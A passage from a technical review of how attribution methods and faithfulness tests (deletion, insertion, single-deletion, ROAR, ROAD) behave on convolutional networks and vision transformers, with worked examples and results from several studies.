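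DAVE handles the two problems separately. It first treats the attention weights, normalisation factors and activation gates as constants in the backward pass, which leaves only the effective transformation. It then repeats the calculation on slightly rotated or shifted copies of the picture, moves each result back into place and averages them. Patterns tied to the patch grid end up in a different place each time, so if the shifts cover all 16 positions of the grid evenly, a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels averages out to a constant, while evidence that moves with the object remains. Finally, DAVE averages over noisy copies to remove fine-grained noise and multiplies the result by the picture.

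Wróbel and colleagues report that DAVE's maps are more stable and more precise than those of earlier methods. In one illustration, they rotate a picture by 5° and shift it by 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically. DAVE marks the same features before and after, but two existing transformer methods do not. This comparison favors DAVE because it averages over small rotations and shifts.

Discarding the variation terms can hide a patch's influence on attention. Suppose the class token splits its attention equally between patch A, with value 0, and patch B, with value 2. The output is 1, and the effective transformation attributes all of it to B. If a test drops A's token, B gets all the attention and the output rises to 2. A therefore influenced the output by diverting attention from B, but its attribution score is zero. A deletion test detects this kind of influence, so the cleaner map does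 not necessarily score better.

Multiplying by the picture also affects such tests. A pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero, so the map's scores are implicitly relative to an all-zero image. In the linear model discussed earlier, such a map suits a test that fills removed pixels with zero, but it can rank pixels in the wrong order if the test fills them with something else.

Two other methods address the same problem. *SkipPLUS* computes the map without the transformer's first few layers, which excludes noise from those layers and from the patch embedding. *LibraGrad* (2025) prunes and rescales paths in the backward pass without changing the network's prediction. If a benchmark uses "gradient" for ResNet-50 and one of these repaired versions for ViT, it compares two different procedures. If it uses the plain gradient for both, the gradient gives the network's effective transformation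 for ResNet-50, but for ViT it gives a sum in which that transformation may be the smaller part.

### Relevance propagation with rules for attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a rule for each type of layer, and the rules for convolutions don't cover attention, so no single formula works on both architectures. Nishankar and colleagues tried the version in Captum, a general attribution library, but it ran on none of their eight networks because each contained a layer it did not support.

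AttnLRP supplies the missing rules for a standard ViT. Suppose a class token gives two patches attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the patches have values of 5 and 10. The output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.

AttnLRP's first rule divides the credit for each product of a weight and a value equally between the two factors. The weight 0.8 and the value 5 have a product of 4, so each receives 2. The other weight and value receive 1 each, which keeps the total at 6. Multiplying each factor by its own gradient would instead credit 4 to the weight 0.8 and another 4 to the value 5, twice their product. AttnLRP also divides the credit for the product of queries and keys equally.

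The second rule passes relevance from the attention weights back through the softmax to the numbers $Z_{ij}$ that went into it. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with its tangent at the current point. The rule that Nishankar and colleagues print simplifies to

$$R_{Z_{ij}} = Z_{ij}\Big(R_{A_{ij}} - A_{ij}\sum_k R_{A_{ik}}\Big)$$

If the softmax inputs are 1.39 and 0, which produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first patch receives 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55 and the second receives 0. The first patch's relevance is negative because its value of 5 is below the output of 6, so more attention to it would lower the output. The relevance entering the softmax was 3, and the relevance leaving it is −0.55. The difference goes to the constant term of the tangent, which isn't assigned to any input. AttnLRP maps on a transformer therefore needn't add up to the class score.

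The third rule passes relevance through layer normalisation unchanged. It avoids the problem described above, where the ordinary gradient multiplied by the token sums to zero.

These rules cover a plain ViT but not Swin, PVT or EfficientViT, whose layers merge patches, shrink grids or use other forms of attention. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) report that when software fell back on ordinary gradients for such layers in five networks of this kind, the total relevance either dropped to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times its proper size. The maps still located the object well, so a localisation test would not have revealed the fault.

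HiLRP replaces the growing list of special cases with four types of operation:

- linear maps, such as those that produce queries and keys
- products of two quantities that both depend on the input
- normalisations and gates
- rearrangements, such as cutting a grid into windows

Each type of operation has one rule that preserves the total. For example, merging four neighbouring patches needs no rule of its own, because it only places their tokens end to end, normalises them and applies a matrix. For attention, HiLRP uses an older rule called CP-LRP, which in its original form treats the attention weights as constants. With the weights held constant, the two values in the example above would receive 4 and 2, the patches' actual contributions to the output.

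Defining a method by types of operation is sensible because the method can then run on many networks without new decisions for each. But according to the text, hybrids such as MobileViT need an extension, although a summary table marks them as covered. Keeping the total constant is also a weak requirement, because a map that assigned the entire class score to the top left pixel would meet it.

HiLRP's best-known result is a pointing-game score of 0.97 on EfficientViT, against 0.55 for competing methods. The 0.55 matches Grad-CAM's score on EfficientViT-B2 in another benchmark by several of the same researchers, but in that benchmark SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored 0.92, and Integrated Gradients and LIME scored 0.90. The HiLRP paper notes that a fixed blob in the middle of the picture saturates this test. It also states that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT because the network has no final spatial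 grid, but the other benchmark confirmed that it has a 7 × 7 grid.

### Native methods in a wafer-inspection audit

Because methods change so much between architectures, it might seem fairer to explain each network with a method made for it. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) did this in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* for networks that classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. Their "native-readout" hypothesis is that a method is more faithful the closer it is to the mechanism the network uses to reach its decision. Attention rollout uses a ViT's attention matrices directly, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients.

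Each network was trained three times on wafer maps of 64 × 64 pixels, then given deletion tests in which deleted pixels were set to zero. ViT-Tiny with rollout had a deletion score of 0.211. With Grad-CAM, the scores were 0.432 for Swin-Tiny, 0.495 for a ResNet-18 with added attention modules and 0.525 for DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The gap was just as large on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, so the ViT's lower accuracy did not cause it.

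This comparison changes both the network and the method. Several further tests help separate their effects, though most used only one trained copy of each network. The last column shows results from MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products.

| Network and its own method | Own method | Random order | RISE | Own method, blur fill | Own method, MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
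| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

The random-order scores are nearly the same for all four networks, so a difference in their tolerance of zeroed pixels can't explain the gap. RISE, which needs only the outputs, finds decisive regions on every network and almost closes the gap. RISE has an advantage because it builds its maps by setting regions to zero, as the test does. Even so, its results show that both convolutional networks have decisive regions that Grad-CAM missed, since Grad-CAM's maps did about as badly as a random order on both.

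Jia and colleagues also tested one crossed pair, Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, which scored 0.492, against 0.480 for random order on the same network. They take this as proof that rollout's advantage comes from the method and not from the transformer or its small patches. But they applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer, and one of their figures shows a blank map for ViT-Tiny, which they describe as expected for a network that isn't convolutional. The map has to be blank at the last block's output if the classifier reads only the class token, because the patch tokens there get no gradient. If the other maps were blank too, the test removed pixels in an arbitrary order, and its score can't be used to judge Grad-CAM at a layer where the patch tokens do get a gradient.

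The same doubt applies to their estimate of what makes rollout work. Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, between rollout and Grad-CAM on the ViT. They attribute about 42% of rollout's advantage over the convolutional networks to reading attention directly and 52% to combining all 12 layers. The 52% figure comes from a sound, if limited, comparison, because both maps come from attention on the same network. The 42% figure is more doubtful because the convolutional networks may not have produced a rollout map to compare with the ViT's attention map.

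Grid size is another likely cause. ViT-Tiny used patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so rollout had 256 cells to rank. Swin-Tiny's last grid on these small images was 2 × 2, and a map with four cells can't follow a scratch or a ring, whichever mechanism it is computed from. If the convolutional networks kept their usual amount of downsampling, their last grids were also 2 × 2, which would explain why their Grad-CAM maps showed a blob filling one corner of the wafer, in nearly the same place for every class of defect.

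The results on MVTec AD are consistent with this. Those images were 256 × 256 pixels, which gives Swin-Tiny a final grid of 8 × 8. Grad-CAM did better on all three other networks than rollout did on the ViT. But the networks were also pretrained here, the task had only two classes, and Jia and colleagues tested one trained copy of each network. Blur fill removed rollout's lead even on the wafers, where the images and grids were unchanged. Running Grad-CAM on the ResNet's earlier 16 × 16 feature maps, and on the ViT at the input to its last block, would give both networks 256 cells and a working gradient.

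## How training and use of evidence change the scores

Deletion and insertion scores also depend on how each network combines the parts of an image and on how confident training has made its predictions.

### Redundancy and joint dependence

Evidence is redundant when any one of several small regions is enough for the prediction, for example when a network can recognise a school bus from either its front or its lettering. Under joint dependence, the prediction requires many regions together, and hiding one is enough to lose the prediction.

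Suppose a picture has four patches and only patches 1 and 2 matter. A redundant network outputs 1 if it sees at least one of them. An additive network outputs 0.5 for each. A jointly dependent network outputs 1 only if it sees both. A map that ranks patches 1 and 2 at the top is right for all three, yet with the same fill value in both tests the scores are:

| | Redundant | Additive | Jointly dependent |
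|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Insertion score | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| Random-order score | 0.708 | 0.500 | 0.292 |

Redundancy and tolerance of the fill value both raise all three scores, so a benchmark that reports only deletion and insertion scores can't be used to separate their effects.

Redundancy can also change the method ranking. Occlusion hides one region at a time. On the redundant network, hiding patch 1 or patch 2 alone changes nothing, so Occlusion gives both a score of zero. RISE hides many regions at once. With half the patches visible on average, it gives patches 1 and 2 a score of 1 and the others 0.75, which is the right order. In the ImageNet benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, Occlusion had the worst deletion score on ViT-Base but ranked seventh of 11 on ResNet-50. This is consistent with ViT-Base not needing any single 10 × 10 square,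 but they did not test this.

### Counting the sets of patches that suffice

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, measured how networks combine evidence. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into a 7 × 7 grid, blurred most of the patches, and searched for sets of unblurred patches that gave at least 90% of the probability for the full picture. They called a set minimal sufficient if no smaller part of it also reached 90%. The search kept only the five best candidates at each step, so it may have missed some sets. They then removed patches from each set one by one and counted the subsets that still gave at least 50% of the full picture's probability.

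| Network | Sufficient sets per picture | Patches per set | Subsets at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (C2) | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if it has many small sufficient sets of patches but few subsets of those sets still work. Any one of the sets can support the prediction, but the network depends on the patches within a set together. They call a network compositional if thousands of subsets still work, so that removing a patch lowers the probability without destroying it. The additive network above is a simple example of a compositional network.

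Attention doesn't explain the split. ConvNeXt-T is convolutional but has thousands of working subsets, like Swin-T. DeiT-S loses most of its subsets when it is trained to imitate a convolutional network (distillation), though the distilled model also has one extra token. The difference held across three separately trained copies of each model, with 3,731 ± 1,257 subsets for DeiT-S and 432 ± 65 for the distilled version.

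The paper describes most convolutional networks as having more and smaller sets than ordinary transformers. This is true of ResNet-50 with newer training, but the older ResNet-50 and VGG19 have fewer sets than Swin-T and DeiT-S. The two ResNet-50 models differ only in training, so training caused the difference between them.

The subset counts are also sensitive to outliers and to how hidden patches are filled. A set of seven patches has 126 smaller non-empty subsets and a set of 14 has 16,382, so a few pictures with large sets can dominate an average. When Jiang and colleagues filled the hidden patches with zeros instead of blur, the count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 on Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 on ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 on ResNet-50. Swin-T still had more subsets than ResNet-50 with zeros. It also had more sets (10.03 against 6.62), but they were smaller (6.99 patches against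 7.65), whereas with blur they had been larger.

### Normalisation against attention

Jiang and colleagues then trained variants of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T to find out which part of the design produces the working subsets. They first reduced the area each layer covers, using 3 × 3 filters in ConvNeXt-T and 4 × 4 attention windows in the first two stages of Swin-T. In these versions, they replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation or group normalisation, which normalises groups of channels together within one image.

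| Subsets at 50% or more | Original | Smaller filters or windows | Same, batch normalisation | Same, group normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 | 3,090 | 673 | 7,477 |
| Swin-T | 7,268 | 4,276 | 943 | 7,039 |

The smaller filters and windows removed about 40% of the subsets. Batch normalisation then removed 78% of the rest in both networks, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few channels dominate the prediction because it treats each channel separately. The strongest channels in the networks' last blocks stood out more with batch normalisation.

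The variants that change only the normalisation, and keep their convolutions or attention, are the study's best evidence for an effect of architecture. The pattern is still not a fixed property of layer normalisation, because distillation also removed most of the subsets from DeiT-S.

### Deletion scores on the same networks

The study also reports insertion and deletion scores for maps from iGOS++, a method that optimises a mask directly for each picture. To allow for differences in confidence, Jiang and colleagues rescaled each score s to

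$$\bar{s} = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

where t is the network's average confidence on intact pictures and b its average on fully blurred ones. The scores of each network with its own maps were:

| Network | Deletion, blur | Insertion, blur | Deletion, zeros | Insertion, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.111 | 0.944 | 0.082 | 0.617 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.125 | 0.926 | 0.097 | 0.649 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.151 | 0.947 | 0.155 | 0.683 |
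| Swin-T | 0.129 | 0.943 | 0.155 | 0.745 |
| DeiT-S | 0.127 | 1.008 | 0.138 | 0.762 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 0.095 | 0.995 | 0.094 | 0.831 |

With zeros as the fill, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T have the same deletion score, well above ResNet-50's. A convolutional network can therefore have a high deletion score like ViT-Base's in the ImageNet benchmark. Distillation lowers DeiT-S's score by 0.044, slightly more than the 0.041 gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50.

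With blur, the deletion scores of ResNet-50 and Swin-T differ by only 0.004. The three ResNet-50s with newer training score between 0.159 and 0.178, worse than Swin-T and DeiT-S. On this test, changing how ResNet-50 was trained changed the deletion score about ten times as much as switching from ResNet-50 to Swin-T.

The three networks with thousands of working subsets also have the three highest deletion scores in the table. A connection is plausible, because a network that keeps its prediction on many partial pictures should lose probability slowly, but the normalisation experiment gives it little support. Batch normalisation removed 78% of the subsets, and the deletion score with blur fell only from 0.145 to 0.142 on the modified ConvNeXt-T and from 0.128 to 0.109 on the modified Swin-T. Insertion scores rose to 1.237 and 1.106. A score above 1 means the partial pictures gave more confidence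 on average than the intact ones.

The gap between networks also depends on the attribution method. With Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by their effect on the output, ResNet-50 had a deletion score of 0.179 and Swin-T had 0.297. iGOS++ almost closed that gap under blur, so much of it probably comes from Score-CAM missing decisive regions on Swin-T.

Separately trained copies of one network rely on partly different regions, as do networks with different architectures. When Jiang and colleagues tested Swin-T with ResNet-50's maps instead of its own, its insertion score fell from 0.943 to 0.818. With maps from another copy of Swin-T, the score was about 0.869, so more than half of the drop occurred without a change of architecture.

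### Confidence changes both scores

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number doesn't change its predicted classes. It also doesn't change the order of the scores in a gradient map computed from the logit, because every score is multiplied by the same factor. But it does change the probabilities, and the deletion and insertion scores change with them.

Take a network with 1,000 classes and a picture whose four patches add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the logit of the correct class. All other logits are zero. The correct map removes the patches in that order, so the logit falls from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0. The scores after rescaling are:

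| Logits multiplied by | Probability, intact picture | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.104 | 0.241 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.197 | 0.486 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.369 | 0.690 |

The deletion score more than triples from the first row to the last. Most of the difference remains after dividing each score by the predicted probability for the intact picture, which gives ratios of 0.16, 0.21 and 0.37. Rescaling the logits changes the shape of the deletion curve as well as its height, because the softmax curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

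Larger logits can reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose one map removes the patches worth 4, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and another removes those worth 3, 4, 2 and 1. With the original logits, their deletion scores are 0.229 and 0.256, so the first map is better, since lower is better. With logits 1.5 times as large, the scores are 0.529 and 0.390, so the second is better, although the maps and the evidence are unchanged. Such a reversal is possible only if the two maps' deletion curves cross, which may often happen with real methods.

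Confidence also affects the measures of redundancy. In this example, the original network has one minimal sufficient set, made up of the patches worth 4, 3 and 2. After the logits are multiplied by 1.5, it has two, one made up of the patches worth 4 and 3 and the other of the patches worth 4, 2 and 1. The network now looks more redundant, though it adds up its evidence as before. Some of the differences that Jiang and colleagues found in the number and size of sets could therefore come from confidence.

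Users often rescale logits in this way to adjust calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. In temperature scaling, they divide all logits by a constant chosen on held-out pictures. Two laboratories testing the same network would get different faithfulness scores if only one had applied this step.

### What the training recipe does to the curve

Several common parts of a training recipe act on the probability curve, in different directions:

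- **Random erasing** paints over a rectangle in a training picture and keeps the label. It rewards a network for ignoring holes, which should raise both curves.
- **CutMix** replaces a rectangle with part of another picture and divides the label by area. A picture that is 60% cat gets a target of 0.6 for "cat", so the network learns to lower its output as the visible area shrinks.
- **Mixup** blends two whole pictures and their labels, which also rewards intermediate probabilities.
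- **Label smoothing** limits confidence. With the usual setting of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target for the correct class is 0.9001, which a network reaches when that logit leads every other by 9.1. Without smoothing, a larger lead always reduces the training loss.

The original DeiT recipe combines all four, so their net effect is hard to predict. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the newer ResNet-50s had worse deletion scores than the older one, but their training recipes differ in several ways, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test the parts separately.

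The ImageNet benchmark does not separate this effect from that of architecture. Kowsar and colleagues used the older of torchvision's two sets of ResNet-50 weights. The newer set was trained with label smoothing, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing. Rerunning the benchmark with the newer weights would show how much of the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base remains when only the ResNet's training changes.

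The more recent benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues also leaves the question open. It holds the pictures, preprocessing, target class and metrics constant, but uses publicly available weights for networks with about 9 to 88 million parameters. The researchers acknowledge that this design can't separate the effects of architecture from those of model capacity, and it can't separate them from the effects of training either.

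### Robust training on ResNet-18

An earlier study, *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), kept the network the same but changed the training. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and another with noise added to the pictures. They also trained a Bayesian version, which represents its weights as probability distributions. The deletion and insertion tests covered the first 45% of pixels, used the mean colour as the fill and recorded accuracy. The researchers divided each curve by the random-order curve for the same network.

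They tested six methods. A calculation from their published rankings gives these rank correlations with the normally trained ResNet-18:

| Network | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on noisy pictures | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Guided Backpropagation rose from fourth to first on deletion after training with noise, although the layers and the method were unchanged. With six methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the table can't show how much of each ranking carries over. Still, the correlation of 0.60 between two trainings of one network isn't far above the 0.41 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base.

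Accuracy also differed, from 84% for the normal network to 70% for the one trained with noise and 68% for the Bayesian one. Grad-CAM used the first convolutional layer instead of the usual last one. It ranked first on insertion for all three networks but last or next to last on deletion. On the normal network, the two tests had a rank correlation of −0.83.

Nielsen and colleagues concluded that both tests might be unreliable and proposed EvalAttAI, which removes no pixels. It repeatedly adds a small multiple of the attribution map to the picture and records how far accuracy falls:

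$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad took the top two places on all three networks, but the test favours gradient maps by construction. For small steps, the output changes by approximately $\varepsilon\, a \cdot \nabla F$, and for a map $a$ of fixed length, the size of this change is greatest when $a$ points along the gradient. Robust training did not make the networks consistently more explainable on this test.

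### CLIP and ViT-Base

CLIP and ViT-Base are the nearest thing in the ImageNet benchmark to one architecture with two trainings. ViT-Base learned to predict class labels, while CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. Both image encoders are ViT-B models. The figures from Kowsar and colleagues, with averages and rank correlations calculated from them, are:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
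|---|---|---|---|
| Mean insertion score, 11 methods | 0.353 | 0.371 | 0.283 |
| Mean deletion score, 11 methods | 0.073 | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Random Direction IG, insertion | 0.149 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| Random Direction IG, deletion | 0.082 | 0.169 | 0.106 |
| Grad-CAM, deletion | 0.165 | 0.138 | 0.248 |
| Insertion rank correlation with ViT-Base | 0.86 | – | 0.94 |
| Deletion rank correlation with ViT-Base | 0.41 | – | 0.71 |

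Both CLIP and ResNet-50 have lower deletion scores than ViT-Base for every method except Grad-CAM. CLIP is a transformer, but its deletion scores are closer to ResNet-50's than to ViT-Base's, so the high scores on ViT-Base can't be a general property of transformers.

The rankings on the two transformers are more alike than those on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. Without Grad-CAM, the deletion correlation is 0.96 for the two transformers and 0.59 for ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. Part of the agreement between the transformers comes from Guided Backpropagation, which equals the plain gradient on both.

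Grad-CAM ranks fourth on ViT-Base but last on both CLIP and ResNet-50, so a transformer doesn't guarantee it a better rank. Training could explain the drop on CLIP, but so could patch size. CLIP uses 32-pixel patches, which give it a 7 × 7 grid like ResNet-50's. The study doesn't make clear which patch size ViT-Base used. If it was 16 pixels, Grad-CAM came last on the two networks with a coarse grid and did better on the one with a fine grid. However, *Learn to Rank* found that Grad-CAM scored worst with both patch sizes, which is evidence against a simple effect of grid size.

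It is also unclear which class score the CLIP maps explain. CLIP has no classification layer, so users normally encode the class names with its text encoder, compare them with the encoded picture and multiply the similarities by a learned factor of about 100 before the softmax. Kowsar and colleagues removed the text encoder before computing the maps and don't describe what took its place. They may have stored the encoded class names beforehand. They must have scaled the similarities, because unscaled values lie between −1 and 1, which would keep every probability below 0.01 with 1,000 classes. The choice of factor affects both scores, as in the example with four patches.

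The researchers suggest that training on captions makes gradients less suitable for explaining classes, and they recommend Occlusion for CLIP on medical images. The ImageNet deletion scores for CLIP don't support the suggestion about gradients, since gradient-based methods took the first six places and Occlusion came tenth of 11.

### Which differences are architectural

Some differences come from the model's design, regardless of how it was trained. For example, Guided Backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient in a model without ReLU layers, and Grad-CAM produces a blank map when applied to the output of a standard ViT's last block.

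Jain and colleagues found that ViT-S tolerates black patches better than ResNet-50. This difference is also probably due to architecture, because they trained both models with the same basic augmentation. Their result supports the direction of the difference under their training recipe, but not its size under other recipes. The effect of batch normalisation on working subsets is also architectural, though it is unrelated to attention.

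The evidence doesn't justify attributing the higher deletion scores on ViT-Base to architecture. CLIP and the distilled DeiT-S are transformers but have lower scores, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, scores as high as Swin-T when deleted regions are filled with zeros. Grad-CAM's better deletion rank on ViT-Base can't be attributed to architecture either, because patch size and training could explain it.

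The closest comparison so far is between ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, which are similar in size and use similar modern training recipes, but it lacks random-order scores and covers only a few attribution methods. Wróbel and colleagues ran deletion tests on four models with nearly the same architecture but different training: ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16, DeiT-III-B/16 and a self-supervised DINO ViT-B/16. A benchmark could include random-order scores and method rankings for such a group and for a ConvNeXt of similar size. The spread within the group would then show how large a gap between the two families has to be before training is an unlikely explanation.

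## Whether the difference remains under other faithfulness tests

Deletion and insertion scores depend on how well an attribution map matches the network, how the network reacts to the fill value, how confident it is and how it combines evidence. Other faithfulness tests hold some of these factors constant. If the gap between convolutional networks and transformers closes under such a test, a factor held constant probably contributed to the gap.

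### Deleting one familiar patch

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed the in-domain single-deletion score for comparisons between networks. It works as follows:

1. Divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid of 16 patches.
2. Fine-tune the network on ImageNet for 30 epochs, with one random patch set to zero in half of the training pictures.
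3. Delete each patch of a test picture in turn and record how far the logit of the target class falls.
4. Add up the attribution scores inside each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all test pictures.

A score of 1 means that the map always puts the patches in the right order, and an uninformative map scores about 0.

Confidence can't affect this score, because only the order of the drops counts. If removing four patches one at a time lowers a logit by 4, 3, 2 and 1, multiplying all logits by 1.5 changes the drops to 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5 but keeps their order. In the example with 1,000 classes, the same change nearly doubled the deletion score.

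A general sensitivity to the fill also cancels out. Deleting one patch at a time gives drops of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for toy model A, which responds only to evidence, and 0.55, 0.475, 0.4 and 0.325 for model B, which also reacts to the fill. The correct map scores 1 on both models, even without fine-tuning. The holes also have the same shape for every attribution method. Fine-tuning deals with the remaining problem, a fill whose effect depends on its position in the picture.

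The fine-tuning results also show how much of a network's tolerance comes from training. For each picture, Hesse and colleagues deleted the patch whose loss did the most harm:

| Network | Accuracy on intact pictures, before and after fine-tuning | Accuracy without the worst patch, before and after | Points lost to the deletion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6%, 72.1% | 36.4%, 46.3% | 35.2, 25.8 |
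| ResNet-50 | 76.1%, 76.9% | 41.9%, 54.0% | 34.2, 23.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4%, 82.7% | 57.9%, 64.6% | 23.5, 18.2 |

Before fine-tuning, ResNet-50 lost 10.7 points more than ViT-B/16 under the deletion. After both networks were fine-tuned on images with a missing patch, the difference was 4.8 points, so more than half of the ViT's advantage had disappeared.

### What changes on ResNet-50 when the patch is familiar

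On ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues also ran an ordinary incremental-deletion test and the single-deletion test without fine-tuning. Higher is better in all three columns:

| Method | Incremental deletion | Single deletion, original network | Single deletion, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.528 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
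| Integrated Gradients, random reference image | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference image | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Gradient | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM loses almost a third of its single-deletion score when the network is familiar with the fill that replaces a deleted patch. Integrated Gradients with a random reference image loses hardly anything and rises from fifth to first among the 19 methods. Part of Grad-CAM's lead on the original ResNet-50 therefore came from the network's response to an unfamiliar fill. The shape of the holes can't explain this change, because all methods were tested on the same square patches.

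Removing patches one at a time instead of cumulatively reorders the 19 methods more than fine-tuning the network to make the removal familiar. On the original network, the rankings under incremental and single deletion have a correlation of 0.64, calculated from the published scores. The rankings under single deletion before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.89. With both changes, the correlation is 0.37, about as low as the 0.41 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base for deletion in the ImageNet benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues.

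The ranking under the new test hardly depends on the fill value. Fine-tuning and testing with random noise gives a ranking that has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the zero-fill ranking, and blur gives 0.96. The random values average zero, so close agreement with the zero fill is expected. The blur result is better evidence that the fill matters little. In the experiments by Picard and colleagues, the deletion ranking changed more between fills.

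### VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 under the single-deletion score

The gap between architectures persists under this test. Attribution methods score highest on VGG-16, lower on ResNet-50 and lowest on ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues call the differences drastic, but they show the scores for VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 only in a chart. They describe the method rankings as fairly stable across the three networks. On ViT-B/16, the best methods are Integrated Gradients with a random reference image and Chefer and colleagues' version of relevance propagation for transformers (Chefer LRP). Attention rollout ranks in the middle.

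Confidence and unfamiliar fills therefore can't account for the whole difference in score level. Attention need not be the cause either, because scores vary in the same way among convolutional networks, falling steadily from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. Most methods also score lower on a wider ResNet-50, and removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 raises the score of every method tested. Across the networks in the study, higher accuracy tends to go with a lower best score. VGG-16 is the least accurate of the three architectures and ViT-B/16 the most accurate, so the ViT may be following the same trend as the ResNets.

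Such a trend could come from how networks combine evidence. BagNet-33, a convolutional network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the evidence, scores 0.797 with its own maps, while the best method on ResNet-50 reaches 0.255. Single deletion suits a network that adds up evidence this way, but it works badly when the evidence is redundant. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, deleting any one patch causes no drop, so even a correct map has no order to match. In a real network the drops would rarely be exactly equal, but if all are tiny, minor side effects determine their order. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test ignores combinations of patches. A lower score on ViT-B/16 could therefore reflect redundancy rather than worse maps.

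The grid also fits the networks differently because its patches don't line up with ViT-B/16's tokens. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, each patch is 56 pixels wide, or three and a half tokens, so every deletion erases nine whole tokens and parts of seven more. A 7 × 7 grid would line up with the tokens, but finer grids can give scores close to zero. With 64 patches, most methods on ResNet-50 scored between 0 and 0.06.

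### Retraining with ROAR and smoother fills with ROAD

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains new networks on images with pixels removed, so that the test images resemble the training images. The tester uses a method's maps to delete, say, the 30% of pixels ranked most important from every training and test image, then trains a network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A method scores better the further accuracy falls.

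Hesse and colleagues object that retraining gives every attribution method its own network. Testing ten methods at five removal levels on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 would require training 100 networks, and none of them would be the network whose maps the tester wanted to check. The single-deletion score needs only one fine-tuned copy of each architecture, and fine-tuning ResNet-50 took about seven hours.

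Retraining also means that accuracy is measured on a different network from the one the map explains. If a network recognises school buses by their front, a correct map leads the tester to delete the front from all pictures. The new network can learn to use the lettering instead, so its accuracy stays high and the map looks wrong, even though it was right about the original network. Comparing architectures is harder still, because accuracy also depends on how well a ResNet and a ViT each learn from damaged pictures.

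The shape of the holes can reveal the class. If a method traces the outlines of birds, deleting the pixels it marks leaves bird-shaped holes that the new network can learn to recognise. Hesse and colleagues avoid this leak by choosing the deleted patches at random, so their positions carry no information about the picture.

ROAD (remove and debias), a later test by Rong and colleagues, addresses the leak without retraining. It replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels, which makes the edges of the removed regions harder to see. However, the original network still has to classify images unlike its training data, and these replacements may not affect a ResNet and a ViT equally.

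Neither ROAR nor ROAD has yet settled the question for transformers. Nishankar and colleagues, in their overview of earlier benchmarks, list ROAR as a study of convolutional networks only, and Duan and colleagues also used ROAD only on convolutional networks.

### Removing whole parts of synthetic birds

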